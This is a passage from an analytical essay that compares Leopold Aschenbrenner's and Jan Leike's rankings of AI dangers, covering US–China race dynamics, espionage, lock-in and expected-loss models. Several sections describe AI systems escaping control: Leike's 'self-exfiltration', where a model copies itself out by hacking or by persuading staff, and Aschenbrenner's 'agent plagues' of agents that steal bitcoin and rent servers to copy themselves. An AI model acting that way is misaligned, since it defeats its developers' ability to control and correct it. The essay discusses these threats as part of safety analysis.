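Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. A nuclear deterrent works if enough weapons would survive an attack for the victim to retaliate, so countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome this. Better sensors would find the submarines and launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile still launched. He says the leading country could then destroy its rival's military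 power without taking significant casualties.

His example of missile defence shows how demanding that standard is. He notes that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles that Iran launched at Israel. That was an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if all 300 had been nuclear, about three would have got through.

The same problem affects an attack on the weapons before launch. Suppose a country has *n* warheads and an attacker can destroy each with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

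$$P(\text{none survive}) = p^n$$

If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, it destroys them all only about 13% of the time, and on average two survive. With a 99.9% chance for each, it destroys them all about 82% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying all 200, it needs roughly a 99.995% chance for each.

These attempts would not really be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find all of them, so an attacker with the right technology could do much better than the formula suggests. But one mistaken assumption about the sensor could leave the whole fleet untouched. The attacker could test parts of the plan but could never rehearse all of it against the real enemy.

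Leaders would also have to trust the AI's claim that the attack would work, since by Aschenbrenner's own account nobody could check it. A president could sensibly launch such an attack only if alignment had already been solved well enough to justify risking several cities.

A rival government that feared losing its deterrent would react too. It could scatter its weapons more widely, prepare to launch at the first warning, give field commanders permission to fire, or attack first. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger in a footnote, where he writes that countries will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. A growing American lead could therefore cause the kind of war that heads his list of worries.

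If progress is as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a large advantage in conventional and cyber war seems plausible. A safe, bloodless victory over a nuclear power seems much less plausible, though nobody can rule out future inventions that would allow it. If nuclear deterrents still work against a country with superintelligence, the United States would keep its own deterrent even if China built superintelligence first, so coming second would be very bad for the United States but would not necessarily mean conquest.

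### A dictator nobody could remove

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, officers can stage a coup, and a crowd can become too large to arrest. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could end this dependence. Robotic soldiers and police would obey a single leader perfectly, and AI systems could check every citizen's loyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Researchers call the result lock-in, meaning that advanced AI makes a state of affairs permanent or nearly permanent.

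Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants institutions that let people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end this process whatever its doctrine, so his objection to lock-in doesn't depend on American values being the right ones. The argument applies just as well to an American president with a robot army. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find such power terribly tempting, and he puts his hope in the constitutional tradition.

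Aschenbrenner is less certain about China than his tone suggests. He says he doesn't know what the CCP and its allies intend, and allows that a CCP with superintelligence might behave responsibly abroad. But he points to the party's record, which includes tens of millions of deaths under Mao Zedong, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the end of a free Hong Kong, mass surveillance, and open plans to take Taiwan. This record is strong evidence that the party would use AI to tighten its control at home, but weaker evidence that it would try to rule the world. He also gives little support for the figure of billions of years beyond the claim that the usual ways of losing power would be gone.

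The danger also depends on alignment, because a robot army can keep a dictator in power only if it does what he wants. If China builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the CCP loses along with everyone else. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) argues against Aschenbrenner that the harder countries race, the less likely they are to keep control of AI, and that if they lose control, it hardly matters which of them builds superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner would reply that this is why he wants a comfortable lead rather than a close race, which is a good reply if the United States can get such a lead.

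### Why he prefers a deal from strength to a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the military advantage in having it first.

He compares the problem to nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building another 100 would have changed little. If both sides had promised to have none, a secret 100 would have been overwhelming. He thinks AI resembles the second case, since a few months of secret work could give a country the decisive advantage. Verification would help, but Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI, told Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* in October 2026 that the technology to verify a Chinese halt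 with confidence does not yet exist.

Aschenbrenner proposes instead that the United States secure its lead before negotiating. Once it is clear that the United States will reach superintelligence well ahead of China and other adversaries, it would offer them a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He says the United States dealt with nuclear weapons this way, offering help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for non-proliferation, and that no other approach has been shown to work.

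The United States would have to offer the deal when China was far enough behind to give up, but not so frightened that it would attack American data centres. China would also have to believe the promise of non-interference, although by Aschenbrenner's account the United States would soon be able to break it without consequences. He wants the deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack, but he doesn't explain how the United States would make its promise credible.

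Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds another weakness in the nuclear comparison. Governments could control nuclear weapons because bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium, which are hard to get, but nothing comparable limits the copying of model weights. This is a serious objection, though governments could partly control AI through chips, since a data centre that needs many gigawatts of electricity is difficult to hide. However, running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did, so controlling the largest data centres would not stop everyone from running one.

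### How his forecasts about China have fared

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He thought this would change once the CCP "wakes up to AGI", and he described how China could catch up.

Aschenbrenner expected China's weaker chips to slow it down but not stop it. Chinese factories could make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. Huawei's 910B chip performed about as well as an A100 and cost around $17,000, while Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000. China was therefore paying two to three times as much for the same computing power. Aschenbrenner thought it could afford to because, by his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for at most 60% of the cost of a data centre.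 Tripling the manufacturing cost would add less than 24% to the total.

This calculation covers cost but not quantity. Aschenbrenner called the number of 7-nanometre chips China could produce "a critical open question", and it matters more than the price if the factories can't make enough. Chinese developers' progress since then doesn't show how far they would have got on Huawei's chips alone, because Washington loosened its export controls on better Nvidia chips. As Dubach recounts, the Trump administration scrapped a planned rule on worldwide chip exports in May 2025, announced that December that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 began to judge such exports case by case instead of presuming they should be denied.

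Aschenbrenner did better on electricity. He predicted that power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and that a trillion-dollar one would need about 100 gigawatts. China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total, while American capacity had hardly grown. Dubach credits him with seeing the American shortage about six months before the main industry figures appeared. By May 2026 customers were waiting up to six years for large gas turbines. This evidence supports his account of what holds America back, but it doesn't show that China has used its spare capacity to run larger AI data centres, which is what he feared.

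He was also right that China could compete, but he probably misjudged how. He expected American companies to have far better algorithms, as useful as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger, and to lose this advantage when China stole them. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, built for a fraction of what the leading American companies were spending. Dubach attributes this to published papers and reverse engineering, and sees the same pattern in DeepSeek's later models. He concludes that locking down the laboratories would not have prevented DeepSeek's progress.

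Dubach may be too confident, since successful spying often goes undetected. But the objection is strong even if some theft took place. Aschenbrenner thinks spies could easily pass the essential recipe for a new model to China because someone could explain it in an hour-long phone call. A recipe that simple may also be easy for a good Chinese laboratory to discover for itself.

### The evidence on espionage

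Specialists have mostly supported his complaint about weak security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that AI companies could barely keep out amateur hackers and had no chance against China's Ministry of State Security. The same month, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met with insiders and found pitiful security at some leading companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the CCP has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) called the protection of American AI research dangerously inadequate and thought Chinese intelligence was very likely targeting that research.

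These are judgements about vulnerability and likely targets, not documented thefts of a leading model. They are believable, partly because China has many ways of acquiring technology. In testimony on Chinese cyber operations, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of several methods, alongside buying data from brokers, collecting it through Chinese-made drones and vehicles, and intercepting it in transit. Public evidence from inside the AI companies is sparser. In October 2026, thezvi noted in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. It isn't clear who the employee was working for.

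Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI tightened its physical security after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. But protection against a determined state takes a lot of time and money. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that AI companies are a long way from achieving it, and that doing so would greatly slow research on both capabilities and safety. Good security would therefore reduce the US lead somewhat, even as it protected that lead from theft.

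Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF and led alignment at OpenAI before Leike joined, thinks this tradeoff is worth making. He argued in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that companies should pause work on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Aschenbrenner described almost the same scenario in 2024 and also wanted the labs secured immediately, but he didn't want to pause progress until they were.

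### Has China woken up?

Aschenbrenner advised the United States to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He expected that as AI companies became enormously valuable and software engineers began to automate their own work, the CCP would see what falling behind meant for national power.

Chinese companies now talk about self-improving AI much as American ones do. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

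The Chinese government's beliefs are harder to determine. On 16 November 2026 the CCP's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Four days later President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave few details.

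So the CCP may be recognizing the risk of misalignment at the same time as AI's importance for national power. Aschenbrenner didn't think this would help much, because he expected a government that understood both to race anyway. The *Qiushi* article can't show whether he was right.

Others doubt that China is running the race Aschenbrenner described. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to American reactions to China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030. It argues that the story may rest on basic misunderstandings of China's priorities, and that American companies have used it to win contracts and avoid regulation. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he has often heard people in the industry say "Now, I'm not a China expert, but" and then defend an American strategy that depends on knowing what China will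 do.

These criticisms weaken the claim that China is already making an all-out effort, but they do less to weaken Aschenbrenner's advice, which was to prepare for one. If preparing had little downside, it would be sensible even if such an effort were fairly unlikely. But the downside is large if American preparations persuade China to start the effort, and he doesn't consider that possibility in any detail.

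### What he has said since 2024

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have published a revised ranking of these dangers. His best-known long interview, with Dwarkesh Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, covers espionage, geopolitics and alignment, but it came out on the same day as the essay. Since then he has mostly written to his investors. His letter after the losses of July 2026, described in Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, dealt with borrowing and risk management.

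According to Mint, Aschenbrenner wrote in his 167-page letter of November 2026 that he expects three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 alone, and Claude to be doing 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. One of his scenarios involves "agent plagues", in which AI agents escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers to copy themselves. This misalignment risk is more concrete than the robot rebellion he mentioned in 2024. He also wrote that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", but this is a forecast about investments, and he could believe it without wanting the regulation.

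Aschenbrenner has a personal tie to Anthropic as well as his fund's stake in it. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* notes that he is married to the chief of staff to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and that Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development in the same week. Aschenbrenner estimated that Anthropic's annual revenue rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions.

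Mint's account of the letter mentions no comparison between China and misalignment. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, in *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (2026), reports that the letter predicts a Cold War-like race between the United States and China, and that governments will treat AI mainly as a national security matter by 2027. This report needs confirmation because it differs so much from Mint's. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that Aschenbrenner still expects the race, so the June 2024 footnote remains his latest known ranking.

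## Leike's case for putting misalignment and safety culture first

Leike does not appear to have published a ranking of dangers like the one in Aschenbrenner's footnote. People call him misalignment-first mainly because of a thread he posted on X on 17 May 2024, explaining why he had left OpenAI. In it he discussed how the company divided its people, computing power and attention, but he didn't mention China or weigh misalignment against other dangers.

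### The resignation thread

Leike wrote that he joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do alignment research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.

His most concrete complaint was about compute. Computing's *OpenAI prioritising 'shiny products' over safety, says departing researcher* quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, had sometimes struggled to get compute, and was finding the research harder to do. Less than a year before, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its compute.

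He also thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort getting ready for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (making models behave well even when someone tries to trick them), superalignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He wrote that these problems were hard and that he was concerned the company wasn't on course to solve them.

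Aschenbrenner shared Leike's concern about security and confidentiality, and complained a month later that AI companies could not keep out Chinese spies. Leike doesn't name a thief or give details, so it is unclear from the thread whether he had China in mind, but both men wanted OpenAI to protect its work better. "Misalignment-first" is too narrow a label for Leike's position, since superalignment is only one item on his list. His own term, "safety-first", is closer. He wanted OpenAI to become a safety-first AGI company, so he was not asking it to stop building AGI.

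According to The Decoder, Leike called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor". He wrote that OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity but had let its safety culture come second to products. Safety culture means the habits, incentives and procedures that determine whether an organisation acts on safety concerns when doing so requires sacrifices. He addressed his last post to OpenAI's employees. According to Goldman and Kahn, he told them to act with the gravitas their work called for and said he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change, a software industry term for releasing a product.

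Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more work to do, but did not concede that products had come first. OpenAI said research on long-term risks would continue under John Schulman, who also led the team that fine-tuned its models. Judging whether Leike's charge was fair requires evidence from inside and outside the company, beyond a thread he wrote just after quitting.

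### The argument behind the thread

The thread mostly states conclusions. Leike had given many of the reasons in two long interviews the summer before, one with AXRP and one with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers. Together they suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous.
2. People can probably make such machines safe, but nobody yet knows how.
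3. Finding out takes researchers, compute and time, and much of the work has to come before the machines do.
4. A company that puts products first will not provide enough of these.

If all four are true, a company that wants to build superintelligence safely has to put safety first.

Leike is reluctant to give a number for the first premise. Rob Wiblin guessed in an 80,000 Hours interview with him that the chance of a very bad outcome from AI was between 10% and 90%. Leike said he would probably give the same range, though he thought any more exact answer would depend mainly on his mood. He was more precise about the second premise, telling AXRP that he gave some version of his team's plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from his estimate of about 60% a year earlier.

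The two answers are compatible. Even if the plan works, another company might not use it, or someone might misuse an AI that does what it is told. If the plan fails, people might notice in time and hold back.

Leike's optimism about solving alignment makes neglecting it more serious. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a serious effort has an 85% chance of success and a neglected one has 50%. Neglect then lowers the chance of success by 35 percentage points. It would make no difference if the chance were 5% whatever anyone did, or if developers were going to solve alignment anyway while improving their products. So the argument holds only if alignment can be solved but requires deliberate effort, as Leike believes. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that knowing how to do the work "is not enough to win", because someone still has to do it.

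### What the work needed

Compute mattered so much to Leike because he planned to use it to automate alignment research. For example, his team had used GPT-4 to write an explanation of what each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 responds to, a task no one would have hired people to do. Most of the explanations were poor, and running the method on GPT-4 itself would have been very expensive, but the project gave him an idea of what automated alignment research might look like.

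In 2023 Leike expected no trouble getting enough compute. He told 80,000 Hours that the 20% promise showed OpenAI was serious, since nobody had forced the company to make it, and that he could probably get more with a good plan. If solving the problem only required him to ask around for more chips, he said, "we've mostly won, honestly". Ten months later, he complained that his team couldn't get the compute it needed.

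Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align an automated researcher, and to have that researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, which left a year to use it on superintelligence. Ten months of the first two years had passed when he resigned, so a few bad months were a large loss.

The Superalignment team was also small. In 2023 it had about 20 people, while probably more than 100 at OpenAI were working on RLHF, compared with three to five two years earlier. When ChatGPT became a big product, the old alignment team's work on current models moved to other teams and grew enormously, while its work on future problems became Superalignment.

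This history only partly supports the fourth premise. Selling products led OpenAI to spend more on alignment because customers prefer a model that does what they ask, and Leike told 80,000 Hours that this gives AI companies an incentive to spend on alignment. But the incentive is strongest for problems customers can already see. They have much less reason to pay now for research on supervising a system that nobody can yet build. Competition makes this worse when safety requires tradeoffs. Leike told AXRP that a chatbot that is better aligned but seems a lot less capable would have a hard time in the market.

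### A billion dollars a week

In his AXRP interview, Leike described the situation he feared most. A company has a powerful new system that is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. Releasing it would earn, say, a billion dollars a week. The company agrees to wait a week while the experts run more tests. The results are inconclusive, so they ask for another week, and then another. Each delay costs the company another billion, and the pressure to release it grows.

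Leike thinks the company would hold back a system if everyone knew it was misaligned, since nobody involved wants to release a dangerous one. The problem is that they may not know, so he worried more about measuring alignment than about improving it. Delay can also reduce safety, because the same system might be useful for alignment research.

Leike wanted better tests and outsiders to check the results. He said a company can easily convince itself of whatever it has an incentive to believe, so auditors should be independent, and his own team was badly placed to do the job. He also thought safety reviews should begin before a company starts training a model, because a misaligned system can cause problems inside the laboratory.

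In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leike described OpenAI's nonprofit board as another safeguard, since it had the final say and could refuse to release a system even if releasing it would be profitable. That November the board fired Altman, but he soon returned to his job. Leike doesn't mention this in his thread, but it may help explain why he appealed to the company's employees.

### Theft, misuse and whose values

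Aschenbrenner worries about a Chinese spy stealing a model's weights, while Leike has written more about the model copying itself. In September 2023, on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he called this "self-exfiltration" and described it as a key dangerous capability. A model might do it by hacking the company's computers or by persuading an employee to help. Leike's rule of thumb is that developers control a model as long as it runs on their own servers. Once a copy is on someone else's servers, the loss is probably permanent, whether a person or the model made the copy.

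Ordinary security therefore protects against both dangers, up to a point. Leike told 80,000 Hours that security measures can make it harder for a model to escape, but at some point developers will have to show that it isn't trying to. Aschenbrenner accepts that his proposal to lock down the laboratories would protect against spies for longer than it would against a superintelligence.

Leike also treats misuse as a separate problem that alignment only partly solves. He expects well-aligned systems to resist misuse when they can, but he thinks an AI, like a person, could work for an organisation without realising that it does harm. A footnote to *Alignment is not solved* adds that the simple training methods that made Claude behave better could also be used to make an evil version, just as clever and capable of acting on its own, and that this "would be pretty easy".

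Leike agrees with Aschenbrenner that which values to give AI is a separate question from how to instil them. He told 80,000 Hours that AI should follow some notion of democratic values, and that technology companies shouldn't decide on those values unilaterally. In a March 2023 post on his blog, he proposed using language models to import society's values. He presented this as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", an older idea that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder.

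Even if alignment succeeded everywhere, it could still leave people worse off. Leike imagines companies using perfectly obedient AI to maximise shareholder returns, while the things people value but don't pay for, such as clean air, get worse. He compares this to global warming, which continues although people understand the cause. He also wants to stop AI from giving more power to people who already have a lot. Aschenbrenner fears a similar concentration of power, but his main example is the CCP, while Leike's are companies.

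### Rivals, slowing down and China

Leike knows that a company can't make the world safe by stopping on its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that if OpenAI stopped training more capable models, its competitors could carry on. If the five leading companies all stopped, new ones would start up. Chips would also keep improving, so training a record-breaking model would become cheaper every year. To stop chips from improving, someone would have to persuade the chipmakers, and then the companies that build chipmaking machines.

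Leike called this "a really complicated coordination problem", though he thought humanity could do a lot if things became frightening enough. He didn't want to assume that anyone would solve it, and aimed to make as much progress on alignment as possible in whatever time was available. He thought doubling the speed of alignment research was probably easier than doubling that time, because the field had so few researchers.

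Leike would still support slowing down in some circumstances. Wiblin asked what he would do if alignment had fallen behind capabilities by the end of the four years. Leike said that would be the time to argue that "we should all chill out". The AGI companies would have to get together, put more resources into alignment and slow down work on capabilities. But alignment researchers would first need to have tried hard and be able to show everyone their results, which could then serve as evidence for a pause.

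Leike also thought it would probably have been better to launch ChatGPT a little later. In March 2023 he publicly asked whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy, because many systems built on the same immature technology could all fail together.

Leike expects governments to have a part in this. He said AI companies would have to obey the law if Congress decided to stop dangerous research, and he wanted something like an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI to help with decisions about what is safe. Rules on really dangerous ways of building AI would have to apply in every country, but he offered no way of getting every country to agree and said he wasn't working on that problem. Nothing he said in the interview answers Aschenbrenner's objection that a government could gain enormously by cheating.

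Neither China nor export controls come up in either of the long interviews or in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike may well have views about both, and their absence doesn't show that he thinks the danger from China is small or that he opposes an American lead. His main subject is a technical problem that developers would face in any country.

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the letter argues for deliberately pacing AI development. It is not confirmed whether Leike signed it, so it can't be used as evidence of his current views.

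### Why he joined another company in the race

When Leike announced his move to Anthropic, the only reason he gave was that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). He didn't say what Anthropic had promised him or how its safety culture was better. Fortune suggested that OpenAI's growing problems with trust might be helping Anthropic attract researchers.

Anthropic was also competing in the race. Quartz noted that it had recently secured $4 billion from Amazon and claimed its new Claude 3 models outperformed GPT-4. If competition pushes companies to put products before safety, why help one of the competitors?

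When Wiblin asked Leike in 2023 about doing alignment work at an AI company, Leike said that researchers there see the newest models before anyone else, can experiment on them directly and have far more resources. He said that adding one person to capabilities work makes little difference because so many people already do it, and that adding an alignment researcher makes much more. He named Anthropic and DeepMind as good alternatives to OpenAI.

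This explains why he stayed in the industry better than why he chose Anthropic, since he could have said the same about staying at OpenAI. It explains the move only if Anthropic was also more willing to give alignment the people and compute it needs. He may have had good reasons to think so, but he didn't give them when he moved. Good alignment work also makes models more useful, which helps the company compete. Leike admitted in 2023 that he couldn't promise his team's work would have no effect on capabilities.

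A reader who commented on *Alignment is not solved* raised a deeper worry by comparing AI companies to "George the Chemist", a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. The reader suggested that AI companies, like George, can't help racing ahead and taking shortcuts on safety. Leike's case differs from George's because his job is to make the technology safe, which gives him a better reason to accept. But the comparison does fit his employer, Anthropic, because it and every other company in the race can argue that less careful companies would build powerful AI anyway.

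### When research speeds up

In 2023, Leike thought a very fast jump in AI capabilities was "reasonably likely". He pointed to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which had improved a lot from one week to the next. He expected the process to be less simple for large language models, which take months to train. But if it did go very fast, human researchers couldn't keep up, so he wanted automated alignment researchers that could do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week.

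Such researchers need compute, and so would the automated researchers working on capabilities. A company that kept its alignment team short of compute when progress was slower would have even more reason to do so once research was automated, because every chip used for alignment could instead help it get ahead of its rivals.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike warns that this acceleration has begun and may leave little time to align a superintelligence. If he is right, AI companies will have to decide how much compute to devote to alignment while progress is at its fastest, relying on the safety culture they already have.

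## How the same view of alignment can lead to opposite priorities

Putting one danger before another can mean judging that it is more likely, that it would be worse, or that extra effort against it would do more good. People who agree about how hard alignment is can still rank the dangers differently in any of these ways.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers separately how bad such a regime would be, how likely it is, and how much extra work on the problem would help. 80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian regime that lasted for millennia, or forever, would be as bad as extinction or worse, but it puts the chance of one below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It knows of nobody who works only on this problem, which makes extra effort more valuable, but it thinks individuals would find it hard to make much difference. It therefore ranks the problem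 somewhat below its top priorities.

When Aschenbrenner wrote that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", he didn't say whether he meant the most likely risk, the worst, or some combination. His advice to protect the US lead and Leike's complaint that OpenAI gave safety work too little compute are both about where effort would help. Leike's complaint could be fair even if dictatorship were the bigger danger.

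### Hanania's table

Soon after *Situational Awareness* came out, the political commentator Richard Hanania sorted the possible views into a two-by-two table. Like Aschenbrenner, he assumed that superintelligence would arrive by about 2027 and give its owner a military advantage.

| | Alignment is solvable | Alignment is not solvable |
|---|---|---|
| **China isn't focused on AI** | Go ahead, since the technology could bring great benefits | The United States can slow down by itself |
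| **China is racing** | Secure the laboratories and race to win (Aschenbrenner's position) | Look for an arrangement with the CCP. If there is none, race to build an AI that will probably be misaligned |

Hanania uses "solvable" to mean solvable within a few years, while companies are moving fast. Someone who thinks researchers would need thirty years to align superintelligence belongs in the right-hand column. Hanania finds the bottom right the scariest, because the United States might win the race and still be doomed. He also points out that Aschenbrenner's preference for speed doesn't really depend on China, since there is little reason to slow down if alignment is solvable, even if China is ignoring AI.

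The table explains some disagreements well. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a critic of the essay writes that he would change many of his conclusions if he were as optimistic about alignment as Aschenbrenner, and that Aschenbrenner would change his own if he were sceptical enough. The critic is also more hopeful than Aschenbrenner about finding an alternative to racing.

But Leike gave a four-year plan an 85% chance of success, so he belongs in the table's left-hand column with Aschenbrenner. If China is racing, both men are in the same box and should want the same thing.

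The table classes alignment only as solvable or not, so it leaves out how likely alignment is to fail. It also leaves out how bad a Chinese victory would be and how a government's choices could move the world from one box to another. Hanania himself worries that the essay could cause one such move by persuading China to race. When Patel raised this in their interview, Aschenbrenner agreed that it was a difficult tradeoff and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read his work.

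Hanania thinks Chinese officials often follow foreign examples instead of calculating what would make China powerful. Some Americans expected China to pursue genetic enhancement because they thought it lacked Western scruples. But after an outcry among Western ethicists, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had made the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. If officials think about AI in the same way, American talk of a race could help start one. Genetics may be a poor guide to AI, though, since China's 2017 AI plan already aimed at world leadership.

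### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can add what the table omits. The numbers below are invented, and neither man has endorsed them. Let *q* be the chance that the US side reaches superintelligence first, and *m* the chance that alignment fails, whoever gets there. Losing control to a misaligned AI counts as a loss of 1. If China wins with an aligned AI, the result is authoritarian lock-in, with a loss of *d*. An aligned American victory counts as no loss. The expected loss is then

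$$L = qm + (1-q)\,[\,m + (1-m)d\,]$$

which simplifies to

$$L = m + (1-q)(1-m)d$$

With starting values of *q* = 0.8, *m* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, the chance of losing control is 10% and the chance of lock-in is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Lock-in counts half as much as loss of control, so the two contribute almost equally to the total loss of 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19.

Now suppose the United States can afford one large project. It can raise its chance of winning from 80% to 90%, or halve the risk of misalignment from 10% to 5%. Either project reduces the loss from 0.19 to 0.145. The choice then depends on *d*:

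| Badness of lock-in (*d*) | Loss at the start | *q* rises to 0.9 | *m* falls to 0.05 | *q* rises to 0.9, but haste raises *m* to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.1925 |
| 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.218 |

Two people can agree that the risk of misalignment is 10% and still have opposite priorities. Someone who thinks lock-in is 80% as bad as losing control should improve the lead, while someone who thinks it is 20% as bad should work on alignment.

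The last column shows what happens if the United States improves its lead by hurrying and so makes misalignment more likely. At *d* = 0.5, the whole gain disappears once *m* rises above about 14.7%. At *d* = 0.8, hurrying is still better than doing nothing but worse than halving *m*. So even someone who greatly fears the CCP needs to know how much hurrying would raise the risk of misalignment.

The two projects tie at *d* = 0.5 only because one raises the odds of winning, *q*, by ten percentage points while the other lowers the risk of misalignment by five. At that value of *d*, lowering the risk of misalignment by one point does twice as much good as raising *q* by one point. If the same money and talent could raise *q* by only two points, alignment would be the better choice by a wide margin. Aschenbrenner thinks tighter security would protect a large part of the US lead, while Leike complained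 that his team lacked compute it could have used immediately. Each may have seen a neglected improvement that needed few resources.

The starting value of *m* matters too. If alignment had a 50% chance of failing, halving that risk would do nine times as much good as the same improvement in the lead. If the chance were only 2%, the lead would matter about five times as much. Specialists' views span this whole range. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, describes an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future below 5% and others put it above 95%, a much wider gap than the one between Aschenbrenner and Leike.

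The model also assumes that both countries have the same risk of misalignment. Aschenbrenner says that China might be less cautious, which would make an American victory more valuable. If China's risk is 30% and America's is 10%, with *d* still at 0.5, the starting loss is 0.21. Raising *q* to 0.9 cuts it to 0.155, while halving only the American risk cuts it to 0.17. But if China adopts the same alignment research and halves its risk too, the loss also falls to 0.155. The value of alignment research may therefore depend on whether Americans share it with China.

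The biggest omission from these figures is war, which worries Aschenbrenner more than dictatorship does. Including it would raise the estimated value of a lead if the lead deterred war and lower it if the lead provoked an attack.

### When fear of losing makes disaster likelier

In an older model, a worse defeat makes disaster more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

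Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so *e* plays much the same part as *d*. If no team knows how skilled it or anyone else is, they all settle on

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 1 gives *s* = 0.5, and so a 50% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.8 the chance falls to 37.5%. At 0.5 both teams take every precaution.

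The mechanism is believable, although no real race would become perfectly safe at that point and the model's teams are all equally hostile. A team that thinks defeat is almost as bad as disaster has little to lose by skipping precautions, and its rival reasons the same way. When the teams know each other's skill, doubling the enmity means the leader needs twice as large a lead to take the same precautions.

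This is awkward for Aschenbrenner because his argument for a lead relies heavily on a high *d*. If he convinces both governments that losing would be intolerable, he may also increase *m*. He could reply that hiding the stakes wouldn't keep China from discovering them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects, which would be hard to combine with locking down the laboratories.

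### Is permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction?

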